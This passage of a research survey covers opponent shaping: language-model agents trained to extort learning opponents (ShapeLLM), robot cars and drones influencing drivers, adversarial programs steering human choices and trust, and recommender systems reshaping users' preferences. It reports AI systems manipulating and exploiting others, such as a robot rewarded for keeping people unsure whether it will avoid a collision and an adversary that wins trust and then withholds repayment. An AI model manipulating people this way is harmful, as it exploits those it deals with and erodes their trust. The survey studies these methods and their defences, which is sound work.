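### Training a language model across its opponent's updates

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models and called their method ShapeLLM. The shaper and its opponent both start from gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. Training goes through the following steps:

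1. In each round, both models read the payoffs and the result of the previous round, and each answers with a single letter, such as C or D. The shaper also reads how often each outcome has occurred since the trial began.
2. After 20 rounds, which make up an episode, training updates the opponent to raise its payoff per episode.
3. After five episodes, which make up a trial, training updates the shaper to raise its total payoff over all 100 rounds.

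The opponent therefore updates five times for each trial the shaper learns from. The shaper never observes these updates directly, but its running count of outcomes carries over between episodes and reflects how the opponent's behaviour has changed.

The payoffs differ from those in earlier sections. This table lists the shaper's payoff first, and "first" and "second" refer to the actions in the order listed.

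| Game and actions | Both first | Shaper first, opponent second | Shaper second, opponent first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Matching pennies** (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Chicken** (yield, go straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
| **Stag hunt** (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
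| **Cooperative dilemma** (cooperate, defect) | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The researchers repeated the training five or ten times and averaged the payoffs per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
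| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Cooperative dilemma** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper exploited its opponent in the first three games and helped it in the other two. In chicken it acted like Bully and soon stopped yielding. Every pair of ordinary learners also ended with one driver yielding to the other, but which one yielded was random, so each learner averaged 2. In the stag hunt, 90 per cent of the ordinary pairs settled on hare, while pairs with a shaper always settled on stag.

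In matching pennies, the opponent's strategy could depend only on the previous round, and the shaper learned to predict it almost perfectly. The researchers had cut the ordinary learners' learning rate to a tenth for this game, because at the usual rate those learners settled on fixed choices instead of random ones. The slower learning may also have made the opponent easier to exploit.

The cooperative dilemma changes only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6. The opponent could still gain in any single round by defecting, so the shaper had to make cooperation more rewarding for it over time. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. The shaper gets 4 for cooperating with a defector and only 2 for defecting in return, so it has no reason to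 punish defection.

### How the opponent fell below its security level

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96, while its opponent earned 0.90 less than its security level of 1. This goes beyond extortion, which leaves a payoff-maximising opponent with at least its security level. With these payoffs, a player can get at most about 3.67 from such an opponent, by defecting in two thirds of the rounds while the opponent always cooperates.

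The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. By the end, the opponent's play was far from a best response.

This is probably because the opponent had almost stopped trying anything else. This kind of training can reinforce only the moves a model makes, so a model that nearly always cooperates learns little about what defecting would earn. Garcia Segura and colleagues had a similar problem when they listed the actions in the opposite order. Both models then began by choosing the same action about 99 per cent of the time, and in some runs neither changed until the researchers added a reward for trying both actions.

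The final test games do not show how long the opponent would keep cooperating if it continued to learn. A no-regret learner could not stay this far below its security level.

The shaper kept its advantage in several variations. Against opponents that started with roughly a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of cooperating, it earned between 3.95 and 3.99. When the instructions gave the payoffs as a table, it earned 3.50 and the opponent earned 0.53.

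Extra information alone did not explain the advantage. When the researchers gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes so far in each episode, it did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it averaged 2.60 against 1.38, but when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's actions, the same kind of learner got 1.00 and its opponent got 3.00. A shaper facing an opponent with the new letters earned 2.99.

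The study used a single two-billion-parameter model and two-player games with two actions per player. The models could not talk to each other, and the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings separately for each game. They tested only one-sided shaping and did not put two shapers against each other.

### Agents that adapt within a match

Weis and colleagues studied agents that can shape each other. The agents are small recurrent neural networks, which process a match move by move, much as a language model processes text. The game is again the favour-trading dilemma, and each match lasts 100 rounds.

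These agents adapt at two speeds. Within a match, an agent's parameters stay fixed, but it can still change its play as the record of moves grows. This is called *in-context learning*. Between matches, training changes the parameters.

During training, each agent plays half its matches against another learning agent and half against an opponent that follows a randomly chosen fixed rule based only on the previous round. The agent isn't told which opponent it faces and has to infer the opponent's strategy from the moves.

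Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. One was actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In the other, a network predicts how the match will continue after each possible action and favours actions with higher predicted payoffs. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other but still defected most of the time against fixed opponents that did not respond as tit-for-tat does.

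Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection:

- In one test, the agent received a description of its opponent before the match. For a fixed opponent this gave the exact probabilities, and for a learning agent it was a marker.
- In the other, the researchers removed the fixed opponents, so each agent trained only against another learner.

In the first case an agent no longer needs to work out who it is facing from the moves, and in the second it never meets opponents varied enough to make that skill useful. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on agents learning to adapt within a match.

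To find out why, they split the process into three steps. They first trained an agent against only the fixed rules. It learned to recognise each opponent during the match and switch to a best response.

They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it. The frozen agent's moves still changed from round to round, but it always adapted in the same way, so the new agent could learn to steer it. With the prediction-based method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With actor-critic, it earned about 1.25, but its irregular play suggests that it had found a weakness specific to that network, as KataGo's adversary did.

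Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other. With the prediction-based method, both became more cooperative, first within matches and then across training as their parameters changed. The actor-critic pairs also became more cooperative, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

### Why two extortioners can end up cooperating

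An extortioner rewards its opponent for cooperating more, so when two extortioners meet, each has a reason to become more cooperative (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*).

Suppose two players of the favour-trading game each cooperate 75 per cent of the time after the other has cooperated and 5 per cent of the time after the other has defected. Doing one more favour lowers a player's payoff by 1 but raises the other's chance of cooperating next by 70 percentage points, which adds 1.4 to the player's expected payoff. The table shows what happens over a long match if they become more generous.

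| Player 1 cooperates after cooperation / defection | Player 2 cooperates after cooperation / defection | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 5% | 75% / 5% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 80% / 10% | 75% / 5% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% / 30% | 100% / 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Player 1 gains by becoming more generous even if player 2 stays the same, and player 2 then gains by doing the same. If player 1 instead returned only 70 per cent of favours, its payoff would fall slightly, to 0.16, because player 2 would cooperate less in reply.

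A shaper has no such reason to be generous to an ordinary learner, which simply finds the best response to whatever rule the shaper uses. If the shaper returns 75 per cent of favours, the learner's best response is to always cooperate, and the shaper earns 1.25 while the learner earns 0.50. If the shaper returns only 56 per cent, always cooperating is still the learner's best response, but the shaper now earns 1.44 and the learner 0.12.

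Cooperation therefore requires agents that can both shape their opponents' learning and be shaped in turn. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, agents that took their opponents' learning into account ("shapers") extorted naive learners, but began to cooperate when they then trained against each other. Groups that mixed shapers and naive learners also reached cooperation, while groups of only shapers, starting from scratch, stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners to observe, the shapers had no evidence that their behaviour could change what an opponent learned.

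The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few of the opponent's learning steps ahead, but not when they looked many steps ahead. With a short look-ahead, the simulated opponent stays close to the real one, which is also an extortioner. A long look-ahead gives the simulated opponent time to give in, so the agent learns to extort an opponent unlike the one it actually faces. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against a fixed LOLA agent that had looked 20 steps ahead, and the learner gave in to extortion.

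Even one-sided shaping may benefit the opponent in games with more to gain from cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues tested this in a game where two players harvest apples, which grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a nearby river. Players can also briefly freeze each other. The shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the freezing. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods, because there were more apples for both.

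### Tests on larger language models

No published study appears to have repeated ShapeLLM's experiments with a larger model. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a different shaping method. They first trained several open language models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the models could not simply repeat what their training data contained about it.

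The other two games involve dividing items. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. One player values each hat at 10 and each book at 1, and the other player's values are the reverse. If each player asks only for the items it values more, both get 100. If both ask for everything, each gets half the hats and half the books, worth 55 to each. A player that asks for everything while the other asks only for its favourites gets 105 and leaves the other with 50, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. The third game uses coins whose value to each player is private, and the players exchange messages before making proposals.

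In all three games, ordinary training led the models to play greedily. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. Piche and colleagues ran it at a low reasoning setting and describe it as too cooperative. So a model that cooperates too readily can be exploited even without any shaping of its learning.

Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, avoids LOLA's costly calculations. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

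A₁ + βγA₂S

Here A₂ is the action's advantage to the opponent, S is a discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages in the match, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose a favour has an advantage of −1 to the agent and 2 to the opponent, and βγ is 1. If the match has gone well for the agent, with S = 1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1 and training makes the favour more likely. If it has gone badly, with S = −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3 and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to reward opponents that have treated it well and to withhold favours from the rest.

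Language models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. Piche and colleagues then froze one of these models and trained an ordinary learner against it. The learner failed to exploit the frozen model and moved towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues' frozen agent fared worse in a similar test because it had learned only to make the best of whatever its opponent offered. Both agents were fixed, but the best response to the one trained with Advantage Alignment was to cooperate.

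Advantage Alignment needs the other agents' rewards during training, though not afterwards, so a developer could not easily use it against a stranger's model. Piche and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B only as an opponent and did not train it, so their results don't settle whether larger models are better at shaping others or harder to shape, a question Garcia Segura and colleagues raise.

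## Robots and cars whose habits people learn

The frozen language model that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment held up against an opponent that was still learning, because it withheld favours from greedy opponents. A robot that shares a road or a room with people can withhold less, because it must avoid hitting them. Once people learn when it gives way, they can use that habit to go first. This section measures exploitation against what each side would get if both followed the ordinary right of way.

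### Influence that wears off

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people drive a simulated car alongside a robot car. The robot car predicted the driver's best response to each manoeuvre it could make, then chose the manoeuvre that would earn it the most reward. Its reward rose as the driver slowed down and fell if the cars collided. On the highway, it could merge in front of the driver to make them brake. The drivers earned points for progress, so the robot car gained mostly at their expense.

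Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got along the road.

The online group passed the car more often in the last encounter than in the first, and the people at the wheel got further. The effect sizes below are converted from the published test statistics. For the online group, r runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is usually considered large. For the people at the wheel, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and 0.8 is considered large.

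| Setting | Online, 45 people (r) | At the wheel, 10 people (d) |
|---|---|---|
| **Highway** | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| **Intersection** | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| **Roundabout** | 0.17 | 1.8 |

The online group rarely yielded at the roundabout even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence to lose there. Only ten people took the wheel, so their figures are rough. They had practised alone until they reached expert scores, which makes it less likely that they simply became better drivers. But the other car was always trying to slow people down, so the study cannot separate learning about the robot from getting used to traffic.

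Huck and Müller's students learned to follow a leader over repeated rounds, while these drivers learned to stop following, probably because the robot car was less committed to its move. A firm that has chosen high output cannot take it back, but the robot car could still move aside, and would do better to if the driver kept going, since it also lost reward in a crash.

### Hiding what the robot will do

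Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of making the robot harder to anticipate. One adds random noise to its steering and speed. Another rewards it for taking a path unlike its earlier ones. The third rewards it for keeping people unsure of its aims, in particular whether it cares about avoiding collisions:

R_total = R_robot + λH(b)

Here b is the person's belief about the robot's aims at the next encounter, H is the *entropy* (uncertainty) of that belief, and λ sets how much uncertainty counts. If someone is 95 per cent sure that the robot will avoid a collision, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If they think the odds are even, it is 1 bit, the maximum. In simulations with five types of driver, the car using this third method slowed every type more than the standard or noisy car did.

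The researchers then tested the method with a drone and eleven people, who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower. Each time, the drone flew across their path. The standard drone backed off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The other switched at random between backing off early and backing off late. Everyone made 25 crossings with each drone.

The less predictable drone spent less time backing off (effect size d of about 0.7), but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The test treats 328 pairs of crossings as independent, although 11 people with 25 crossings each would give only 275 pairs. A drone that sometimes waits until the last moment may also back off less for that reason alone, whether or not people can predict it. The standard drone backed off more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, as expected if people were learning its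 habit, but this difference was not statistically significant (d of about 0.4).

### A model of people who adapt

Most earlier methods assume that people react to a robot by an unchanging rule. *A Unified Framework*, which came out of the same research in 2025, drops that assumption. It describes a person with two hidden quantities. The first, z, is their current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule by which they change strategy, such as slowing down whenever the robot merges. Both can change after every move:

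- z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)
- φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

Here s is the physical situation, and a_R and a_H are the robot's and the person's actions. The robot sees s and a_H but not z or φ. It assigns probabilities to the possible values of z and φ, updates these as it watches the person, and chooses actions for their effect over the whole series of encounters. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* shows that methods such as LILI are simpler versions of this model in which φ never changes. The standard leader model is another simplification, which assumes that the person sees the robot's coming moves and chooses the best response to them.

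A simulated driver illustrates what the second equation adds. This driver starts out reacting to the robot car. If the car merges in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, they become aggressive and expect the car to react to them. A crash makes them cautious again. A car could use this rule to merge in every second encounter without making the driver aggressive, but a car that merges every time loses its influence after four encounters. Over 100 encounters, the car with the full model slowed these drivers more than the standard leader did and had fewer collisions.

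In the new study, 20 people each met three robot cars 60 times while driving, half on a highway and half at an intersection. The cars were the standard leader, the same leader with noise, and one that used the full model. All three influenced people at first, but only the full-model car still did at the end. At the intersection, for example, it was still crossing ahead of drivers after 30 encounters.

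The type of car accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in drivers' progress on the highway and 4 per cent at the intersection, as calculated from the published statistics. The tests appear to treat each encounter as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the results. The car with the full model also had fewer collisions than either of the other two at the intersection, but no fewer than the noisy car on the highway.

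Drivers rated the full-model car as harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. Adding noise did not have the same effect, probably because drivers can still tell that a slightly wobbling car is about to merge. However, the full model takes a lot of computation, and the researchers have tested it only with one robot and one person at a time.

### The case for motion that is easy to read

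Robot designers usually want robots to move in ways that reveal their intentions. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge this, and trace the approach to Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). That paper distinguishes *predictable* motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer work out the goal quickly.

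A robot can make its goal clearer by taking a less expected path. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side, and an observer thinks either is equally likely. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that the arm takes a direct path in 60 of 100 reaches for the right-hand cup, and that its path starts out the same way in 40 of 100 reaches for the left-hand cup. Halfway along that path, the observer is 60 per cent sure that the arm is heading for the right-hand cup. If the arm instead swings wide to the right, as it does in 10 of 100 reaches for the right-hand cup and 1 of 100 for the left, the observer is 10/11, or 91 per cent, sure.

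Legible motion suits tasks in which a person will use it to help the robot, such as taking a cup from the robot or carrying something with it. It also helps for a car to make clear that it is yielding. According to *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), pedestrians were more willing to cross when a car signalled that it would give way. If the car also slows early and gently, it may be able to speed up again without stopping, which saves time for both the car and the pedestrian.

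Obscure motion helps a robot when it is competing with a person for something, such as the right to cross first. But Sagheb and colleagues' third method works by making people doubt that the robot will avoid a collision, so it relies on their fear of being hit. The method would be hard to defend in a real car, which has to give way to people and benefits when they know it will.

### Stepping in front of a car that always stops

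A self-driving car that reliably avoids collisions is like the driver in chicken who always yields. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applied the game to pedestrians and cars. On most streets today, pedestrians wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, and its caution is common knowledge, so pedestrians can step out and expect it to stop.

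Whether a pedestrian steps out in front of a car depends on the risk that it won't stop. Suppose the pedestrian gains 1 by going first and loses 100,000 if hit. If the car fails to stop with probability p, stepping out is better than waiting when 1 − p is greater than 100,000p, which means p must be below about 1 in 100,000. The pedestrian therefore waits for a human driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times, but steps out in front of a self-driving car that fails once in a million times.

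The argument holds only if pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. If half the cars are driverless but look like the rest, the risk in the example is still about 1 in 2,000, and waiting is still better. The car must also have room to brake. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) describes a nine-year-old who ran into the road outside a school in Santa Monica. A driverless taxi from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, was travelling at 17 miles an hour. It braked hard but still hit the child, who was not seriously injured.

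Millard-Ball expects that self-driving cars will therefore be slow in dense city centres and that some trips will shift to walking and cycling. The cars might also make congestion worse by cutting in front of each other, since the other car would reliably brake. He suggests that cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or could welcome the change by designing streets around pedestrians.

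Only some of this is exploitation. A pedestrian who walks onto a crossing and makes a car stop is using a right of way they already have, and the car loses an advantage that human drivers get by intimidating pedestrians. Someone who steps out in the middle of a block to force a stop gains at the car's expense, because the car has the right of way there.

### Whether people do it

The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) found no consensus in earlier work. In one study, people felt less comfortable crossing in front of a car that appeared to drive itself, while in another they crossed much as they did in front of an ordinary car. Both studies used a hidden human driver. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) found that people in a virtual-reality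 experiment were more cautious around automated cars, and attributed this to unfamiliarity. By contrast, 493 people in Australia surveyed for *Wait or cross?* (2026) reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers, and saw less risk in doing so.

Millard-Ball's argument depends on people having learned that the car always stops, so few of these experiments test his argument directly. The 2024 review of virtual-reality studies found only five, or 16 per cent, in which the car slowed down in every trial.

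The studies of drivers agree more closely. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated car. The experimenters attributed this to drivers exploiting the car's defensive style. Two other studies, one using Waymo's own recordings, also found that people follow automated cars more closely. Following closely is weak evidence of exploitation, though, because a car that brakes smoothly may be easier to follow. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* that people in a driving simulator accelerated differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them.

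The clearest demonstration is an online game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019). A person's car and a self-driving car started at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and the car that started closer had the right of way. People earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The researchers called it bullying when a person drove onto the bridge without the right of way. The self-driving car followed the right-of-way rule but backed off the bridge if the person bullied it.

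Of the 18 people who played 20 rounds against this cautious car, 16 bullied it more than once and the other two never did. One explained that the other car was "completely submissive". While 91 per cent of the group called the car's driving fair, only 32 per cent said the same of their own. Nobody could be hurt in the game, so it shows what people do once they trust the car to stop, not how readily they would come to trust it on a street.

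In one anecdote from real streets, a driver quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* says she goes ahead of the cars at stop signs, even when they arrived first, because she knows they will stop.

### What Waymo changed

By late 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco had become less accommodating. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that started moving as soon as a pedestrian had passed and went around stopped delivery trucks instead of waiting behind them. One made an illegal U-turn in front of the police. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in such a busy city. *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (electrive, 2025) reports that the cars also hesitate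 less and overtake more quickly.

Ludwick's stated reason for making the cars more assertive was that passive cars disrupt traffic. Bindley, not Ludwick, compared the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, so the change is not an admission that people were exploiting them. Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but this figure covers all its driving and does not measure how the more assertive style affected safety. The recalls that the Los Angeles Times listed in June 2026 were for other faults, such as driving into construction zones and onto flooded roads.

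A more assertive car gives others less time to push ahead, but it still has to stop if someone does. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo that tried to overtake highway patrol cars holding back traffic on a Bay Area freeway, then fell back when officers steered into its path. Bully wins in chicken because it will crash rather than yield, and no operator can program its cars to do the same.

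### Deterring a bully at the least cost

A self-driving car that cannot threaten a crash can still threaten to delay the other driver. Cooper and colleagues built on the idea behind the Godfather strategy, which punishes an uncooperative opponent by holding it to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself, however much Godfather loses by doing so. On the bridge, a self-driving car using Godfather would block an uncooperative driver for ever and never get across itself.

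A *Stackelberg punishment* instead sets a cap, θ, on what the offender may earn, and then finds the strategy that earns the punisher the most within that cap:

maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)) subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

V_A and V_B are the payoffs of the punisher and the offender. π_A is the punisher's strategy, and M(π_A) is the offender's best response to it. With no cap, the result is the leader's best ordinary commitment. Lowering the cap makes the punishment harsher.

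The method works backwards from the end of the game. At each position, it records the most the punisher can earn for each payoff the offender might get. When it reaches the start of the game, it picks the best combination that respects the cap. This is efficient when players take turns and chance plays no part. If a game includes chance events or simultaneous moves, as traffic does, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Cooper and colleagues therefore solved a simplified bridge with only four positions for each car, which still produced about 2.6 million nodes.

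The solution depends on the cap:

| Cap on the person's payoff | What the self-driving car does |
|---|---|
| 12 cents or more | Lets the person cross first |
| 10 to 12 cents | Crosses first, as fast as it can |
| Below 10 cents | Crosses first, but slowly |

If fairness didn't matter, the car would do best to cross first every time, which is Bully's strategy. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents, which made the car block the bridge for 18 seconds before it finished crossing, but only in the round after a person had bullied it. Otherwise it followed the right of way.

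The payoffs in the simplified game show why this should deter people. A driver who pushes ahead earns about 12 cents instead of the 10 they would get by waiting for a car that crosses quickly. The punishment then leaves them with 2 cents in the next round instead of 10 or 12, so they gain 2 cents and then lose at least 8. By this arithmetic, capping their next-round payoff anywhere below 8 cents would make bullying unprofitable for someone who understood the rule, and a milder punishment would delay the car less.

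Thirty-seven people played against the punishing car, and 31 of them bullied it at least once. Fourteen of the 31 then stopped, compared with none of the 16 who bullied the cautious car, a statistically significant difference. The other 17 bullied it again, though most people who played against the punishing car gave up after a few rounds of punishment. One wrote that a single slow crossing was enough to show that the gain from bullying was "quickly lost in the next round". Of the 37 players, 73 per cent called their own driving fair.

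The car also sounded its horn while a person was bullying it and throughout each punishment. Cooper and colleagues found informally that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did. Because the horn sounded during every punishment, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the delay, although people's comments mostly mentioned the delay. The horn makes the punishment legible, which the threat requires, because a driver who mistakes the punishment for a malfunction has no reason to change.

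The experiment also gave the car 20 rounds with the same person. On a real road, a driver who cuts off a driverless taxi may never meet that taxi again, so the fleet would have to recognise the driver and pass the information to its other cars. Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would also hold up everyone else waiting to cross.

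## Steering people towards behaviour that is easy to predict

The punishing car on Cooper and colleagues' bridge got some drivers to follow the right of way, which made them easier to predict and made the crossing fairer. An agent can also steer people towards predictable behaviour that benefits only the agent.

In an invented example, an opponent left alone keeps changing its strategy and earns 4 a round on average. The ego agent can get it to settle on either of two strategies.

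| Where the opponent settles | Ego agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **First resting point** | 6 | 6 |
| **Second resting point** | 7 | 1 |

SILI's stability reward penalises each change in the opponent's strategy. It is the same at both points because the opponent has stopped changing strategy at each. The agent therefore prefers the second point, where the task reward is 7 rather than 6. This holds for any weight on stability unless the task reward has zero weight, in which case the agent is indifferent.

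The opponent gains 2 at the first point and loses 3 at the second, compared with being left alone. The agent would choose the first point if its reward also included the opponent's payoff with a weight w above 0.2, since 6 + 6w is then more than 7 + w. But the agent would have to know that payoff.

### Why an opponent would stay

Wang and colleagues note that an agent cannot always stabilise its opponent. The agent needs some way of behaving that guarantees the opponent's next strategy will be almost the same as its current one. A scripted opponent may meet this condition no matter how little reward it gets.

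An opponent that pursues its own payoff keeps accepting a payoff of 1 only if it knows of no better option. There may be none while the ego agent keeps behaving as it does. In chicken, for example, a driver does best to yield to someone who never yields. But if the opponent could get 4 by walking away, the agent can hold it at 1 only until it discovers this. ShapeLLM's opponent in the prisoner's dilemma had probably not discovered its better option when it kept cooperating for less than its security level.

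### A program that practised on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could learn to steer people. They first trained a recurrent neural network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. The network learned to predict each person's next action from their earlier actions, their rewards and what they had seen.

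The researchers then froze this *learner model* and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it, because training against real people would have taken too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people online. This method resembles opponent shaping, with a person as the learner.

In the choice task, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants picked the target 70 per cent of the time. The learner model, which the researchers had trained on data from 484 other people, picked it 76.4 per cent of the time.

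Simulations suggest how the adversary did this. It first rewarded the target square several times in a row. Once the person favoured it, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the person was unlikely to pick that square, so most went unseen. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the person interested, and briefly raised the rate if they began choosing the other square.

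The adversary had learned to exploit habits specific to people. It got a model of Q-learning programs to choose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time. An adversary trained on Q-learners got the model of people to choose the target 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 73 per cent for Q-learners.

The second task tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. In each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar if they saw a common shape and do nothing if they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10 per cent of trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and could not see how the person responded. The 139 people who faced it averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The comparison excludes anyone who made 32 or more errors.

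People made more mistakes with the rare shape as the task went on, so the adversary showed it more often towards the end. It still spread the rare shapes out, probably because a cluster of them would have made people more alert. The adversary only needed to predict how people behave in general, much as the optimiser could set its schedule in advance against a mean-based learner.

### A selfish trustee and a fair one

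In the trust task, a person and the adversary played ten rounds. In each round, the person received 20 units and could send some or all of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary chose what share to return. If the person sends s units and the adversary returns a share ρ of the tripled amount, the payoffs are:

- person: 20 − s + 3ρs
- adversary: 3s(1 − ρ)

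Together they earn 20 + 2s, so trust creates something to share, but a person who sends nothing is sure to keep 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues built a learner model from the choices of 232 people, then trained two adversaries on it. The selfish adversary maximised its own earnings. The fair adversary's reward depended on the difference between the two players' total earnings, and was highest when the totals were equal.

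The selfish adversary, which faced 209 people, earned significantly more than either the fair adversary or a trustee that made random repayments. It returned a lot at first to gain people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Games against the fair adversary, which faced 155 people, ended with more equal earnings than games against the other two. It repaid more than the selfish adversary, and people sent it more as the game went on.

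The fair adversary also had to build trust. If an investor sends only 4 units, they keep 16 and the adversary has at most 12, so it cannot make the payoffs equal whatever it repays. An investor who received a generous early repayment might therefore be unable to tell which adversary had sent it.

Equal payoffs do not guarantee that the person benefits. If the person sends 5 of their 20 units and gets nothing back, both players end the round with 15, and the person would have done better to send nothing. If the person sends all 20 and gets half of the tripled amount back, both end with 30. The fair adversary's reward is the same in both cases.

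George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, looked for signs of such steering in a choice task and a response-inhibition task. They fitted small neural networks to people's behaviour and calculated the resting point, where a person's preference would settle if the same experience kept repeating. For repeated unrewarded choices of one option, the resting point moved from −0.24 to 1.11 under an adversary. If these are log-odds of choosing that option, as seems likely from the units, the probability rose from 44 to 75 per cent, and people would keep favouring an option that no longer brought rewards. In another version of the abstract, George and colleagues report that the resting points for rewarded choices did not shift significantly.

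About 36 per cent of people resisted the adversary, and they had started out nearly indifferent between the options. George and colleagues say that a person's starting point predicts how susceptible they are (the correlation was −0.60), and they propose monitoring users' resting points for unusual changes. If they measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point, part of the correlation could be automatic, because people who start lower have further to rise.

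### Do recommender systems profit from predictable users?

A *recommender system* chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that a system designed to maximise clicks can get more of them if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". It can more easily find items that a predictable user will click on, and he says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes Russell's claim and asks whether there is any evidence for it. The system could change users in this way without anyone intending it. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes another passage, in which Russell says that the algorithm, like any rational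 entity, learns to change its environment to gain reward, and that its environment is the user's mind.

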